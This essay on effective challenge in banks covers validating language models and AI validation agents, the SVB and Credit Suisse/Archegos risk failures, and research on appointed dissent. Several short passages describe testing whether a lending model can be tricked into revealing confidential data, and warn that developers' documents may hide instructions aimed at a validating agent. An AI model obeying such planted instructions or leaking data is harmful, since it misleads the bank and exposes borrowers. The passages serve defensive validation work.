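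Under their proposal, validators would concentrate on the bank's own use of the model. They would study published research on it, examine the bank's prompts and settings, and ask whether a simpler method would be enough. They would check whether the payslip summaries leave out income or invent it, and whether misspellings change the result. They would also look for types of documents the model handles badly, and try to trick it into revealing confidential data. They might compare its output in the test and live systems, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Most of this work requires people who understand both payslips and language models.

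Human reviewers are too expensive to read everything, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept automated judges, including other language models, if people check a sample. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 summaries as wrong, and people confirm 40 of those. They also read 190 of the 950 unflagged summaries and find four errors, which implies about 20 among all 950. The judge caught 40 of about 60 errors, and the true error rate is about 6%.

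One automated method runs the same request through the model several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the model is making things up. It would miss a consistent error, such as mistaking household income for the applicant's income every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not report how many faults their proposed tests catch. They also wrote for the 2011 guidance, whose replacement excludes generative AI.

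A supplier may also update the model after the validator has approved it. The bank can ask for a fixed version in the contract or repeat its tests after each update. If many banks use the same supplier, a faulty update could affect all of them at once.

### AI tools as validators

AI agents could also do some of the validator's work, such as reading documentation and drafting findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that comparing agents with manual validation overstates what the agents contribute. A bank that introduces an agent also digitizes its records and automates its standard tests, which find faults without any agent.

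Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol therefore runs the fixed tests alone first, then adds one agent task and credits the agent only with faults that the tests missed. It penalizes the agent for raising false alarms about harmless differences, making unnecessary requests, and accepting false statements by the developer. A missing output counts as a missed fault. If the agent finds something that a fixed test could catch, the bank adds that test before the next round. The agent gets credit for discovering the fault, but no further credit for detecting it. People still set severity, approve models and close findings.

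To try out the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote six versions of an artificial scorecard. Two were sound, and the other four contained a total of five faults. The fixed tests flagged three of them. One of the two remaining faults resembles the problem with online loans. The developer calls the predictions acceptable in a note, but one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model expected 20. The other fault is that a study of a variable for applicants' districts omits the evidence needed to see how the variable affects different groups.

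Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted policies, which are fixed rules for responding to a case and involve no AI agent.

| Policy | What it does | All faults found | Faults found beyond the fixed tests | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Gives the correct answers written in advance | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Parrot | Repeats what the fixed tests report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
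| Escalate-all | Also asks for more evidence in every case | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Decoy flagger | Also reports harmless differences as faults | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of a possible 14 |
| Anchored | Also adopts the developer's statements | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Accepts all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults gives the four flawed policies the same score, although the fixed tests found everything those policies reported. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test that compares predicted and actual defaults for each group, the parrot's score rose to 4 of 5 without any change in its behavior.

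These results show that the scoring can separate behaviors that its author had in mind. Nobody has yet used the protocol on a real agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 24 agent outputs from 12 new families of cases, scored by two validators working separately. Even a pilot without a failure would provide little evidence about rare failures, because 12 independent cases without one are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 independent cases without a failure.

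An agent must also save enough staff time to pay for itself. If it costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour, a bank that uses it for 20 validations has to save more than 34 hours on each, after subtracting the time people spend checking the agent's work.

Building a fair test was difficult. Earlier versions of the test software passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects. One defect kept the software from ever running the model it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. AI-assisted reviews found the defects, which suggests that AI can help with this kind of checking. But Ahmadi Achachlouei also used AI models to write parts of the software, and an agent built on the same models might share any blind spots that remain.

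### Dependence without a conflict of interest

Bonuses and the prospect of a job in the lending division don't influence a validator's AI tool, but it may still miss the same mistakes as the developer's. Suppose the developer's tool catches 80 of the 100 mistakes in a new model, and the validator's tool also catches 80% of mistakes in general tests. If the two tools err independently, four mistakes remain after both checks. If both use the same underlying AI model, the 20 mistakes left by the first check are ones that AI model tends to miss, so the validator's tool might catch only five and leave 15. A tool built on a different AI model with the same average accuracy could find more, and so could a person who starts from the raw loan records.

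Human validators can lose their independence in a similar way. Suppose a validator cannot work out why a neural network gives nurses low scores, so she asks the developer. His explanation sounds plausible, and she puts it in her report. The committee then counts the developer's opinion twice, even though nobody tried to hide anything. She lacked the skill to test his explanation, so her judgment depended on his, and a different manager or bonus would not have changed that.

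An AI agent that accepts the claims in the developer's documents creates the same problem. The documents can also contain hidden instructions to the agent, which is one reason Ahmadi Achachlouei wants agents to treat developers' records only as evidence.

The usual reply is that a bank can hire machine learning specialists, pay a consultancy, or ask a developer from its trading division to help validate a consumer lending scorecard. This works well for general techniques such as boosting, which a trading developer can explain without having a stake in consumer lending. It works less well when only the model's developer or supplier has the necessary information, as with the training data of a purchased language model. If the UK figures are right, most firms are in that position with their suppliers.

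Validators can limit this dependence by choosing their tests and writing down the results they expect before they meet the developer. Their reports can also separate what they tested from what the developer told them. The committee could then restrict any use of the model that relies on untested claims.

A bank can also choose a model that its validators already understand. Suppose boosted trees would cut the default rate on 40,000 loans a year from 3% to 2.8%. That would prevent 80 defaults and, at $6,000 each, save the bank $480,000. If the bank needs two more specialist validators at $200,000 each to check the model, it keeps $80,000. A simpler model with half the improvement would save it $240,000 if the existing validators could review it.

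## How the risk functions at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed to stop the business

The measures that mattered most at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Credit Suisse were much simpler than a neural network. Both banks calculated how much they could lose, set limits on it, and then exceeded those limits for long periods without cutting the risk. SVB collapsed in March 2023, in one of the largest bank failures in US history. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client, Archegos, defaulted. The bank itself collapsed two years later, so the Archegos loss alone does not explain its failure.

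### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate limits

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited large sums after raising money. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that SVB's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

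Bonds that pay a fixed rate lose value when market rates rise. SVB said it would hold most of its bonds until they matured, so accounting rules let it record those at cost. By the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on them had reached $15.2 billion, almost as much as the bank's equity capital of $15.5 billion.

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. *Net interest income* is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, and SVB looked at it mainly over the next 12 months. *Economic value of equity* is today's value of everything the bank owns minus today's value of everything it owes, so it includes losses that would take years to reach the accounts. SVB set limits on how far economic value of equity could fall if rates changed. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure states that SVB had breached its long-term limits on and off since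 2017.

SVB's directors were poorly placed to notice. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that the board's statement of acceptable risk used only net interest income, tested only against a gradual fall in rates. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

The most detailed account of what the bank did next comes from a lawsuit in which a trust acting for SVB's former parent company tried to recover $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank. In August 2026, US District Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that the FDIC, which had taken over the failed bank, could keep the money because the parent was liable for mismanagement. Legge, in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*, describes evidence that SVB bought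 another $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in the first nine months of 2021 while it was over the limit, and that its officers never produced the risk-reduction plan its policy required.

### How a new assumption lowered the measured risk

A bank that exceeds such a limit can sell bonds or buy hedges, contracts that gain value when the bonds lose value. It can also change its assumption about how long depositors will stay, which SVB had to estimate because most of its customers could withdraw at any time.

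The estimate matters because cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise. The bank can invest the money at the higher rates while still paying depositors little, and it gains more the longer the deposits stay. In the calculation, this gain offsets part of the loss on the bonds.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of bonds, $92 million of deposits and $8 million of equity. Its policy is that a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates must not reduce the economic value of its equity by more than 40%. The bonds have a duration of 6.2 years, so they lose roughly 6.2% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives this duration for the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for two years, a one-point rise reduces the present value of what it owes depositors by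 about 2%, or $1.84 million.

| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $6.2 million | $1.84 million | $4.36 million (55%) | Over the limit |
| 4 years | $6.2 million | $3.68 million | $2.52 million (32%) | Within the limit |
| 6 months | $6.2 million | $0.46 million | $5.74 million (72%) | Far over the limit |

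Doubling the assumed life of the deposits brings the bank back within its limit, even though its bonds and deposits haven't changed. If customers leave after six months, the bank's true exposure is more than twice what it reports.

SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, when it began to assume that deposits would stay at the bank longer. A consultant's study and some in-house analysis supported the assumption, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers found it unsubstantiated. Many of the deposits were new, the bank had little historical data, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. A good validator would have asked about all of this, just as the scorecard's validator had to ask whether online applicants resembled branch borrowers.

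Romer's *Juice the Profits* quotes a Washington Post report in which two anonymous former employees said that executives changed the model's assumptions despite some staff's concerns. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether those staff were validators.

The new assumption helped only briefly. Customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, deposits became shorter-lived, and SVB went over the limit again. Meanwhile, SVB had started removing its hedges in March 2022 and removed the last ones protecting its income from rising rates in July, because managers had become more worried about falling rates.

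In October 2022 SVB also changed the assumptions in its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could pay depositors during a crisis. At the end of August the test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. One change reduced the amount SVB needed by about $8 billion, and another reduced it by about $5 billion. The reviewers could not establish why management had made the changes, but thought the timing should have worried supervisors.

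### The missing chief risk officer

SVB's chief executive decided in February 2022 to replace the chief risk officer, who left in April. On the day the bank failed, Prakash (2023) drew attention to the vacancy in *Silicon Valley Bank had no official chief risk officer for 8 months*. The Federal Reserve's reviewers wrote that the search for a successor lasted until December, while the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* dates the vacancy from April 2022 to January 2023.

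A committee of senior risk officers ran the department in the meantime. Many were new, and in August 2022 they were "still completing baseline assessments". Federal rules required a bank of SVB's size to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors chose not to cite SVB for lacking one because it was trying to fill the post.

SVB had a chief risk officer throughout 2021, so the vacancy cannot explain that year's purchases. Judge Freeman found that this officer knew about the continuing breaches and had "virtually abdicated" the job of leading risk management. This fits the evidence from many banks that a risk officer's standing matters more than whether the post exists. The vacancy may have mattered more in July 2022, when a respected chief risk officer might have opposed removing the remaining hedges.

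On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion on March 10, when regulators closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and traded mainly through *swaps* with banks. In such a swap, the bank pays the client any gain on a group of shares, and the client pays the bank for any loss. The client also deposits *margin*, money the bank can keep if the client fails to pay.

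After Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse's board appointed four directors to investigate, with help from the law firm Paul, Weiss. They interviewed more than 80 people and published their findings as Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Two groups at the bank were supposed to control the risk. A small risk unit inside the business set Archegos's margins and dealt with the client. Credit risk managers, who were independent of the business, rated Archegos and set limits on how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted. Each group had one analyst for Archegos.

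Because of this separation, the business also could not see Archegos's total assets, cash and internal rating, which the credit risk managers could see. The credit risk managers, in turn, did not know some of what the business learned in its regular conversations with the client.

In reviews between 2012 and 2016, Credit Suisse's credit risk managers cited Archegos's "poor risk management practices and procedures", its dependence on one person and a risk of fraud. Even so, they raised its rating several steps in those years, partly because its assets had grown.

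The business kept making concessions to Archegos. In 2017 it waived a charge meant for one-sided portfolios, on condition that Archegos's bets did not lean more than 75% in one direction. Archegos exceeded that threshold several times, and the bank allowed the fund up to five months to get back below it.

In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins on its swaps and said a competing bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut its standard margin rate from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Credit Suisse's analysis showed that Archegos's total margin would still be almost three times the loss expected in a severe crisis, but this was true only of the portfolio Archegos held at the time.

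The lower rate was especially dangerous because the margin stayed fixed in dollars. Suppose a client takes out a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits $7.5 million. The shares double in value, and the bank pays the client the $100 million gain. The margin now covers only 3.75% of a $200 million position. If the shares then fall by 10% and the client can't pay the $20 million it owes, the bank loses $12.5 million. At the old rate, the client would have deposited $20 million, and the bank would have lost nothing.

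Credit Suisse had the right to ask Archegos for more margin when the fund's positions grew too large relative to the trading volume of the shares. The positions regularly grew that large, but the business never used this right, apparently because it was afraid of alienating the client.

In November 2019 Credit Suisse's credit risk managers recommended more than doubling one of Archegos's exposure limits, although the firm's assets had just fallen by 40%. They left Archegos's rating unchanged. Like SVB's new deposit assumption, a higher limit makes breaches rarer without making the bank safer.

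In February 2020 the head of the business's risk unit died. Credit Suisse replaced him with a managing director who had covered Archegos in sales and marketing for several years. The new head also became Archegos's main contact at the bank. Archegos built up large bets on rising shares that year and persistently exceeded its limits.

Credit Suisse's counterparty committee discussed Archegos in September 2020, but the bank did not reduce the risk. In early 2021 the bank tried and failed to move Archegos to *dynamic margining*, in which margin rises with the risk of the portfolio. The committee discussed Archegos again in March 2021, again without effect, and nobody escalated the problem. Hetzner (2021) reported that senior managers did not know about the bank's exposure until Archegos collapsed.

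The shares Archegos held fell sharply in the week of March 22. Credit Suisse had returned $2.4 billion of collateral to the firm days earlier, according to Bloomberg. The bank later removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay from staff.

### Which conditions were missing

| Condition | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The chief risk officer lacked experience of large banks, and nobody compared the interest-rate model's predictions with outcomes | The directors questioned the competence of both business and risk staff |
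| Incentives | Weak risk management did not reduce executives' bonuses | The unit that set margins belonged to the business that wanted to keep the client |
| Influence | Internal auditors reported faults in the interest-rate models from December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed | Two committee discussions did not reduce the exposure |

The evidence on incentives is the weakest because it mostly concerns the people who took the risks, rather than how SVB paid the people who were supposed to challenge them. Judge Freeman noted that SVB's chief financial officer received his largest cash bonus, about $1.4 million, in 2021. An investment manager testified that the same officer had pressured him to buy riskier, higher-yielding assets, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Recounts Pressure For 'More Yield' At FDIC Trial*.

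SVB also had a financial risk group that, in the Federal Reserve's words, "acted more in collaboration than as an effective challenge to the business". The reviewers did not explain why. The group's members may have lacked the skill to argue, seen no benefit in arguing, or learned that nobody would listen. The case shows that creating a risk group does not guarantee independent judgment, though a supporter of separation could also see it as a warning about working too closely with the business.

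It is similarly unclear why the former salesman at Credit Suisse did not act more firmly. He may have been loyal to a client he knew well, or he may have had too little experience in risk management. The directors found no fraud or ill intent.

Their report is also inconsistent about the bank's systems. The introduction says that the systems worked well enough to identify the critical risks, but the main conclusions include a "failure of risk systems" and too little investment in technology and staff. The first statement suggests that staff lacked the will or the power to act, and the second that they also lacked good tools. Both could be true if the systems were poor but still gave enough warning, but a bank would spend its money differently depending on which problem mattered more.

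It is also unclear what senior managers could have known. *Risk.net*'s *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules required the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on its risks. The Paul, Weiss investigation did not establish who reviewed them at Credit Suisse. At a lower level, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster*, each of two co-heads believed the other ran the business.

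SVB's former managers dispute much of the case against them. Law360's *Ex-SVB Treasurer Says No Risky Actions Taken Before Failure* reports the former treasurer's testimony that he never saw anyone do anything he thought would endanger the bank. But Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens* reports that the former chief financial officer conceded SVB had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition. Officers also said they had ignored the breaches because they doubted the model, but Judge Freeman called that explanation a pretext. Her ruling could still change on appeal.

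The main reports also come from organizations with something to defend. Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the investigation of their own bank, and the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of SVB. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff than the Federal Reserve's review was, and less inclined to blame looser regulation.

### What two failures can show

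Stulz argues that a large loss does not by itself show that risk management failed. A bank's directors might approve an investment that earns $100 million in 98 years out of 100 and loses $2 billion in the other two. On average it earns $58 million a year. If the risk staff calculated these odds correctly and the directors could afford the loss, a bad year would be bad luck. Risk management fails when staff measure a risk wrongly, do not report it to the people who should decide, or let it exceed what those people accepted.

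Credit Suisse failed this test in at least two ways, since Archegos stayed over its limits and senior managers did not know. SVB broke its limits for years and changed its model without good evidence, but it is a harder case because its risk staff did report the breaches to a board committee. Stempel (2026) reports in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* that the judge also found that the directors had encouraged officers to take excessive risks. One could therefore argue that SVB's directors wanted the risk and that better reporting would have changed little. But directors who wanted it could have raised the limit openly, and the full board may never have seen the figures.

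Sanneh (2026) reported in *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits* that SVB's former parent accused regulators of using hindsight to criticize decisions that had been reasonable at the time. Until 2021 supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong. On March 1, 2023, only one of the 24 stock analysts who covered SVB advised selling its shares. The best evidence against the parent's argument is a letter from May 2022, more than nine months before the failure, in which supervisors called SVB's risk management program ineffective and criticized its internal auditors for not challenging management enough.

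Neither case shows how much effective challenge would have helped. The FDIC's expert calculated that SVB would have avoided at least $4.52 billion in bond losses if it had kept to prudent limits. The bank's unrealized losses were $17.7 billion at the end of 2022, so it would probably still have had large losses and the same nervous depositors.

The cases also lack a proper comparison group, because people studied these banks after they had lost money. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks fail, all with weak challenge. If 50 of the 1,000 have weak challenge, 20% of those 50 fail. If 990 have it, about 1% of them fail, almost the same as the rate for all banks. The ECB's inspections suggest that weak challenge is common, including for counterparty credit risk, the type of risk that hurt Credit Suisse.

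Several banks financed Archegos and faced the same fall in share prices, which allows a limited comparison between them. Together they lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's decisions therefore probably made its loss worse, but the banks also differed in how much they had lent and how quickly they sold the shares.

We can learn even less about model validators from the two cases. At Credit Suisse, the people who failed to stop the business were mainly credit risk managers and the business's own risk unit. The bank's measures had already flagged the danger and people ignored them, so they might also have ignored more accurate measures if a validator had improved them.

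SVB is the more relevant case because its managers changed a model in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found that the bank had no adequate second-line group to challenge the assumptions behind its interest-rate measures, but they did not say in their account of the change whether a validator had examined it. SVB may have bypassed its validators, or the validators may have approved the change or objected and been overruled, and a different condition for effective challenge would have been missing in each case.

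Supervisors did little to settle the matter. SVB told them in January 2022 that it was considering assuming a longer life for deposits. The Federal Reserve OIG noted that supervisors examined model risk management at SVB's parent company in July and August and recorded no findings. Three months later they called SVB's interest-rate simulations unreliable, because the model had predicted that income would rise while it was falling. The summer examination may not have covered that model. When SVB was smaller, a single examiner had sometimes reviewed interest-rate risk, investments, liquidity and model risk within two or three weeks.

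Validators could still have made it harder for SVB's officers to use doubts about a model as an excuse for ignoring a limit. If managers may ignore a limit whenever they doubt the model behind it, they can cite any known fault in the model as a reason to take more risk. A bank could instead require them to obey the limit until a validator has tested their objection. Under that rule, the officers would have had to explain their doubts before buying the $32.7 billion of bonds.

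## Whether appointed dissenters change decisions

At Silicon Valley Bank, the group that should have challenged the business mostly went along with it. One remedy is to order someone to disagree. Such a person is usually called a *devil's advocate*, after a post Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century. Its holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*).

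Unlike an appointed dissenter, a validator is free to conclude that a scorecard is sound. But business managers may see validators as people paid to object, so it helps to know what happens to appointed dissenters.

### Experiments with appointed critics

In a typical experiment, small groups read a business case and recommend a strategy. In groups that use devil's advocacy, some members draft a plan and list its assumptions, others attack it, and the group revises the plan until everyone accepts it. In groups that use *dialectical inquiry*, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. A third set of groups simply talk until they reach a consensus. Judges then rate the recommendations.

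Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three methods in 1986. Both methods with built-in conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together. These effects matter in a bank, where validators review the same developers' models year after year.

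Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, later compared each group with its own members. They reported that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while the consensus groups did not. A group could beat its average member just by adopting its best member's plan, so the consensus groups were apparently not using some of what their members knew.

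Other experiments instead compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with expert advice that nobody criticized. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that groups in past research did better with either method than with such advice. In Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, devil's advocacy also did better than uncriticized advice.

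The scorecard example illustrates why dialectical inquiry might bring out better assumptions. A devil's advocate on the approval committee could object that 2,000 trial loans are too few to support an online launch. But a member who had to build a rival plan would have to start from an opposite assumption, such as that online applicants overstate their incomes by 20%. That assumption leads to a higher cut-off and to the question of who checks the incomes.

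Neither method supplies facts that nobody brings to the meeting. Teams often fail to share information that only one member has, a problem that *Uncovering hidden profiles* addresses. If the committee's only member from the branches knows about the payslip checks and doesn't mention them, a critic who has read the same file as everyone else may never ask about them.

### Role-play and real disagreement

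The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that groups can get the benefits of dissent by assigning it. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, so the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

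The devil's advocate mainly prompted thoughts that supported the participant's original view, whereas real dissent prompted more thinking in new directions. This experiment left open what the devil's advocate believed, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested three versions of the role in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). The group knew that the advocate agreed with the position he had to argue, knew that he disagreed with it, or did not know what he thought. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the groups' solutions. Groups with a real dissenter did better than groups with any of the three advocates.

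Being assigned to dissent seems to have weakened the advocate's effect on his listeners, even when he believed his own arguments and they knew he did.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A listener who meets real disagreement may wonder what the other person has noticed, but has no reason to wonder about a role-player's objections and can concentrate on answering them. Once the majority has answered them, it may feel that it has tested its plan and become more confident in it. A committee could then cite the exercise as proof that the plan was challenged.

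These results are compatible with Schweiger's. Schweiger and his colleagues compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. An appointed critic could easily be better than none and worse than a sincere one. The studies also used different measures, and a participant who has many original thoughts about a case may still make a poor decision.

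A committee whose members all agree can appoint one of them to argue the other side, but it can't make that person sincerely disagree. Its only other options are to go without a critic or to bring in someone who has examined the question separately. A validator who has spent eight weeks with the scorecard and thinks it is unsafe for online use is a real dissenter, so the committee should let her argue her own case instead of asking a supporter of the launch to do it.

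### From the laboratory to the organization

Many participants in these experiments were students, but that is probably not the main weakness. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner tested fast-advancing middle managers over a longer period in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989). The conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus.

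The personal risks of dissent are harder to reproduce in a laboratory, where a dissenter faces only an awkward hour with strangers. Dissenting at a bank might lose someone a promotion, so people who sincerely disagree may keep quiet. Appointing them to dissent could make it safer to speak, since it is easier to tell the head of lending "I have to raise this, it's my job" than "I think you are wrong." Experiments in which the dissenter's messages are written in advance can't measure this advantage, which may be the best reason to appoint a dissenter.

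A committee that hears the same devil's advocate every month for years may learn to ignore him, which a group in a short experiment has little time to do. The experimental groups also had all their evidence in front of them, while a validator can collect more.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence officers had thought war unlikely. The government appointed the Agranat Commission to investigate. The military created a devil's advocate unit on the commission's recommendation, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*.

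*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) gives the fullest description of how the unit worked. Its officers regularly criticized the reports of military intelligence's analysts and wrote papers arguing against them. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defense establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the office of the director of military intelligence and to all major decision makers, so the heads of the analysis departments could not block them.

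Kuperwasser said the unit's staff were very experienced and creative, and that the analysts regarded them highly. He had run the research division, whose work the unit criticized, for five years until 2006, so he knew the unit well. But he was also defending his directorate against the charge that military culture stifled different opinions.

Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticizing their own department's conclusions. Analysts seldom wrote these memos, although Kuperwasser said senior officers did not criticize those who did. He suggested the memos might be rare because the official assessment already included analysts' views. Analysts may also have been reluctant to criticize colleagues they had to keep working with.

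A 2023 book by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, who had access to internal documents, gives a less encouraging account. According to INSS's review of the book, *Intelligence Supervision*, the unit was founded to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", and this strained its relations with the research division. Its staff could be excluded from the analysts' discussions as a result, and so lose some of the knowledge they needed to criticize well. The book therefore recommends a mixture of confrontation and dialogue. Validators who work far from developers have much the same difficulty getting the knowledge they need.

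The paper also found that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. If so, the unit's influence depended on one relationship and could disappear when a new head took over, even if all its memos still went to the same people.

Neither Kuperwasser nor the review names a decision that the unit changed. Sternberg and his co-authors would not consider this decisive, because they judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by whether its assessments prove right. Such competition may well improve analysts' work, but the standard is very lenient, since the unit could meet it in a year when every important warning failed.

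### The warnings of September 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit had warned of a confrontation four times in the weeks before, according to a Channel 12 report summarized in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

| Date | Form of the warning | Audience |
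|---|---|---|
| September 21 | Written note | Decision makers in the military and the government |
| September 26 | Written note | Decision makers in the military and the government |
| September 26 | Speech | Military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session |
| September 27 | Argument in a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

Most officials believed Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that it would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. These details come from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when he had a strong incentive to present his warnings as clear. However, he gave dates and said the notes had circulated widely, and others could check both. The Cipher Brief also reports that senior officials ignored two written assessments from September.

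His access was therefore excellent, but it was not enough, possibly because his readers expected him to disagree. Suppose one month in 100 is followed by a major attack. A unit whose job is to contradict the consensus might issue a warning in 90% of those months but also in 50% of the others. Its warning would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 1% to 1.8%. An analyst who rarely raises the alarm might warn in only half of the months before an attack and in 2% of the others, and her warning would raise the estimate to about 20%.

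These numbers are invented, and judging the unit fairly would require its whole record, including the confrontations it predicted that never happened. But even when the chance of damage is only 1.8%, a precaution that would prevent the damage is worth taking if it costs less than 1.8% of that damage.

Warnings from people without an appointed role fared no better. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes repeated alarms from junior analysts and border sentries. A sergeant in a signals intelligence unit wrote that Hamas had practiced its attack plan and could carry it out on order. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant was a sincere dissenter with specific evidence, so people's tendency to discount a devil's advocate cannot fully explain why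 dissent was dismissed.

Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders who would not question their assumptions and had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. They also describe a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women, and informal procedures that limited how widely reports circulated. The devil's advocate's argument about why Hamas might attack and the sergeant's evidence of how would have made a stronger case together than either did alone.

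When Hanauer and Connell wrote, the prime minister had refused to create an independent national inquiry. The military published the results of its internal review in February 2025 (Roll 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*). Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that many of the patterns of 1973, including groupthink, had returned before the attack despite decades of study.

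People draw opposite lessons from the unit, which had shrunk to a handful of staff by 2023. The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to test assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians. Sternberg and his co-authors believe a culture of criticism cannot exist without an institution devoted to it. The events of 2023 fit both views, because the unit was weak and the culture around it was hostile to dissent. A bank can do both by training its developers to look for faults and keeping its validators.

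### The CIA's Red Cell

American intelligence officials had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, so they considered a similar unit. William Colby, who led the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried a devil's advocate three times and spent most of 1974 on a study. Marchio used declassified papers to reconstruct what happened to that study.

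The managers they interviewed raised several of the objections Nemeth later tested. Some thought the role would push a person toward extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was a role. Others asked what a policymaker should do with a contrary view that its author might not hold. George Carver, a senior official, accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume they always are. Many preferred to settle disagreements early, among the analysts writing a paper.

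The staff also observed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect. The same could happen in any organization that lets the people under review design the review.

In February 1975 a general on Colby's staff proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. Marchio found no sign that Colby ever decided on the proposal.

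The CIA finally created such a unit, the Red Cell, within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wanted it to think unconventionally and to write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". According to Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, the staff were mainly CIA analysts, sometimes joined for a tour by analysts from other agencies. The unit began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects.

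A week before the United States invaded Iraq, the Red Cell wrote a report on the possibility of exile for Saddam Hussein. The report, dated March 13, 2003, was numbered 107. If the numbering began with the unit, the Red Cell had written about six reports a month.

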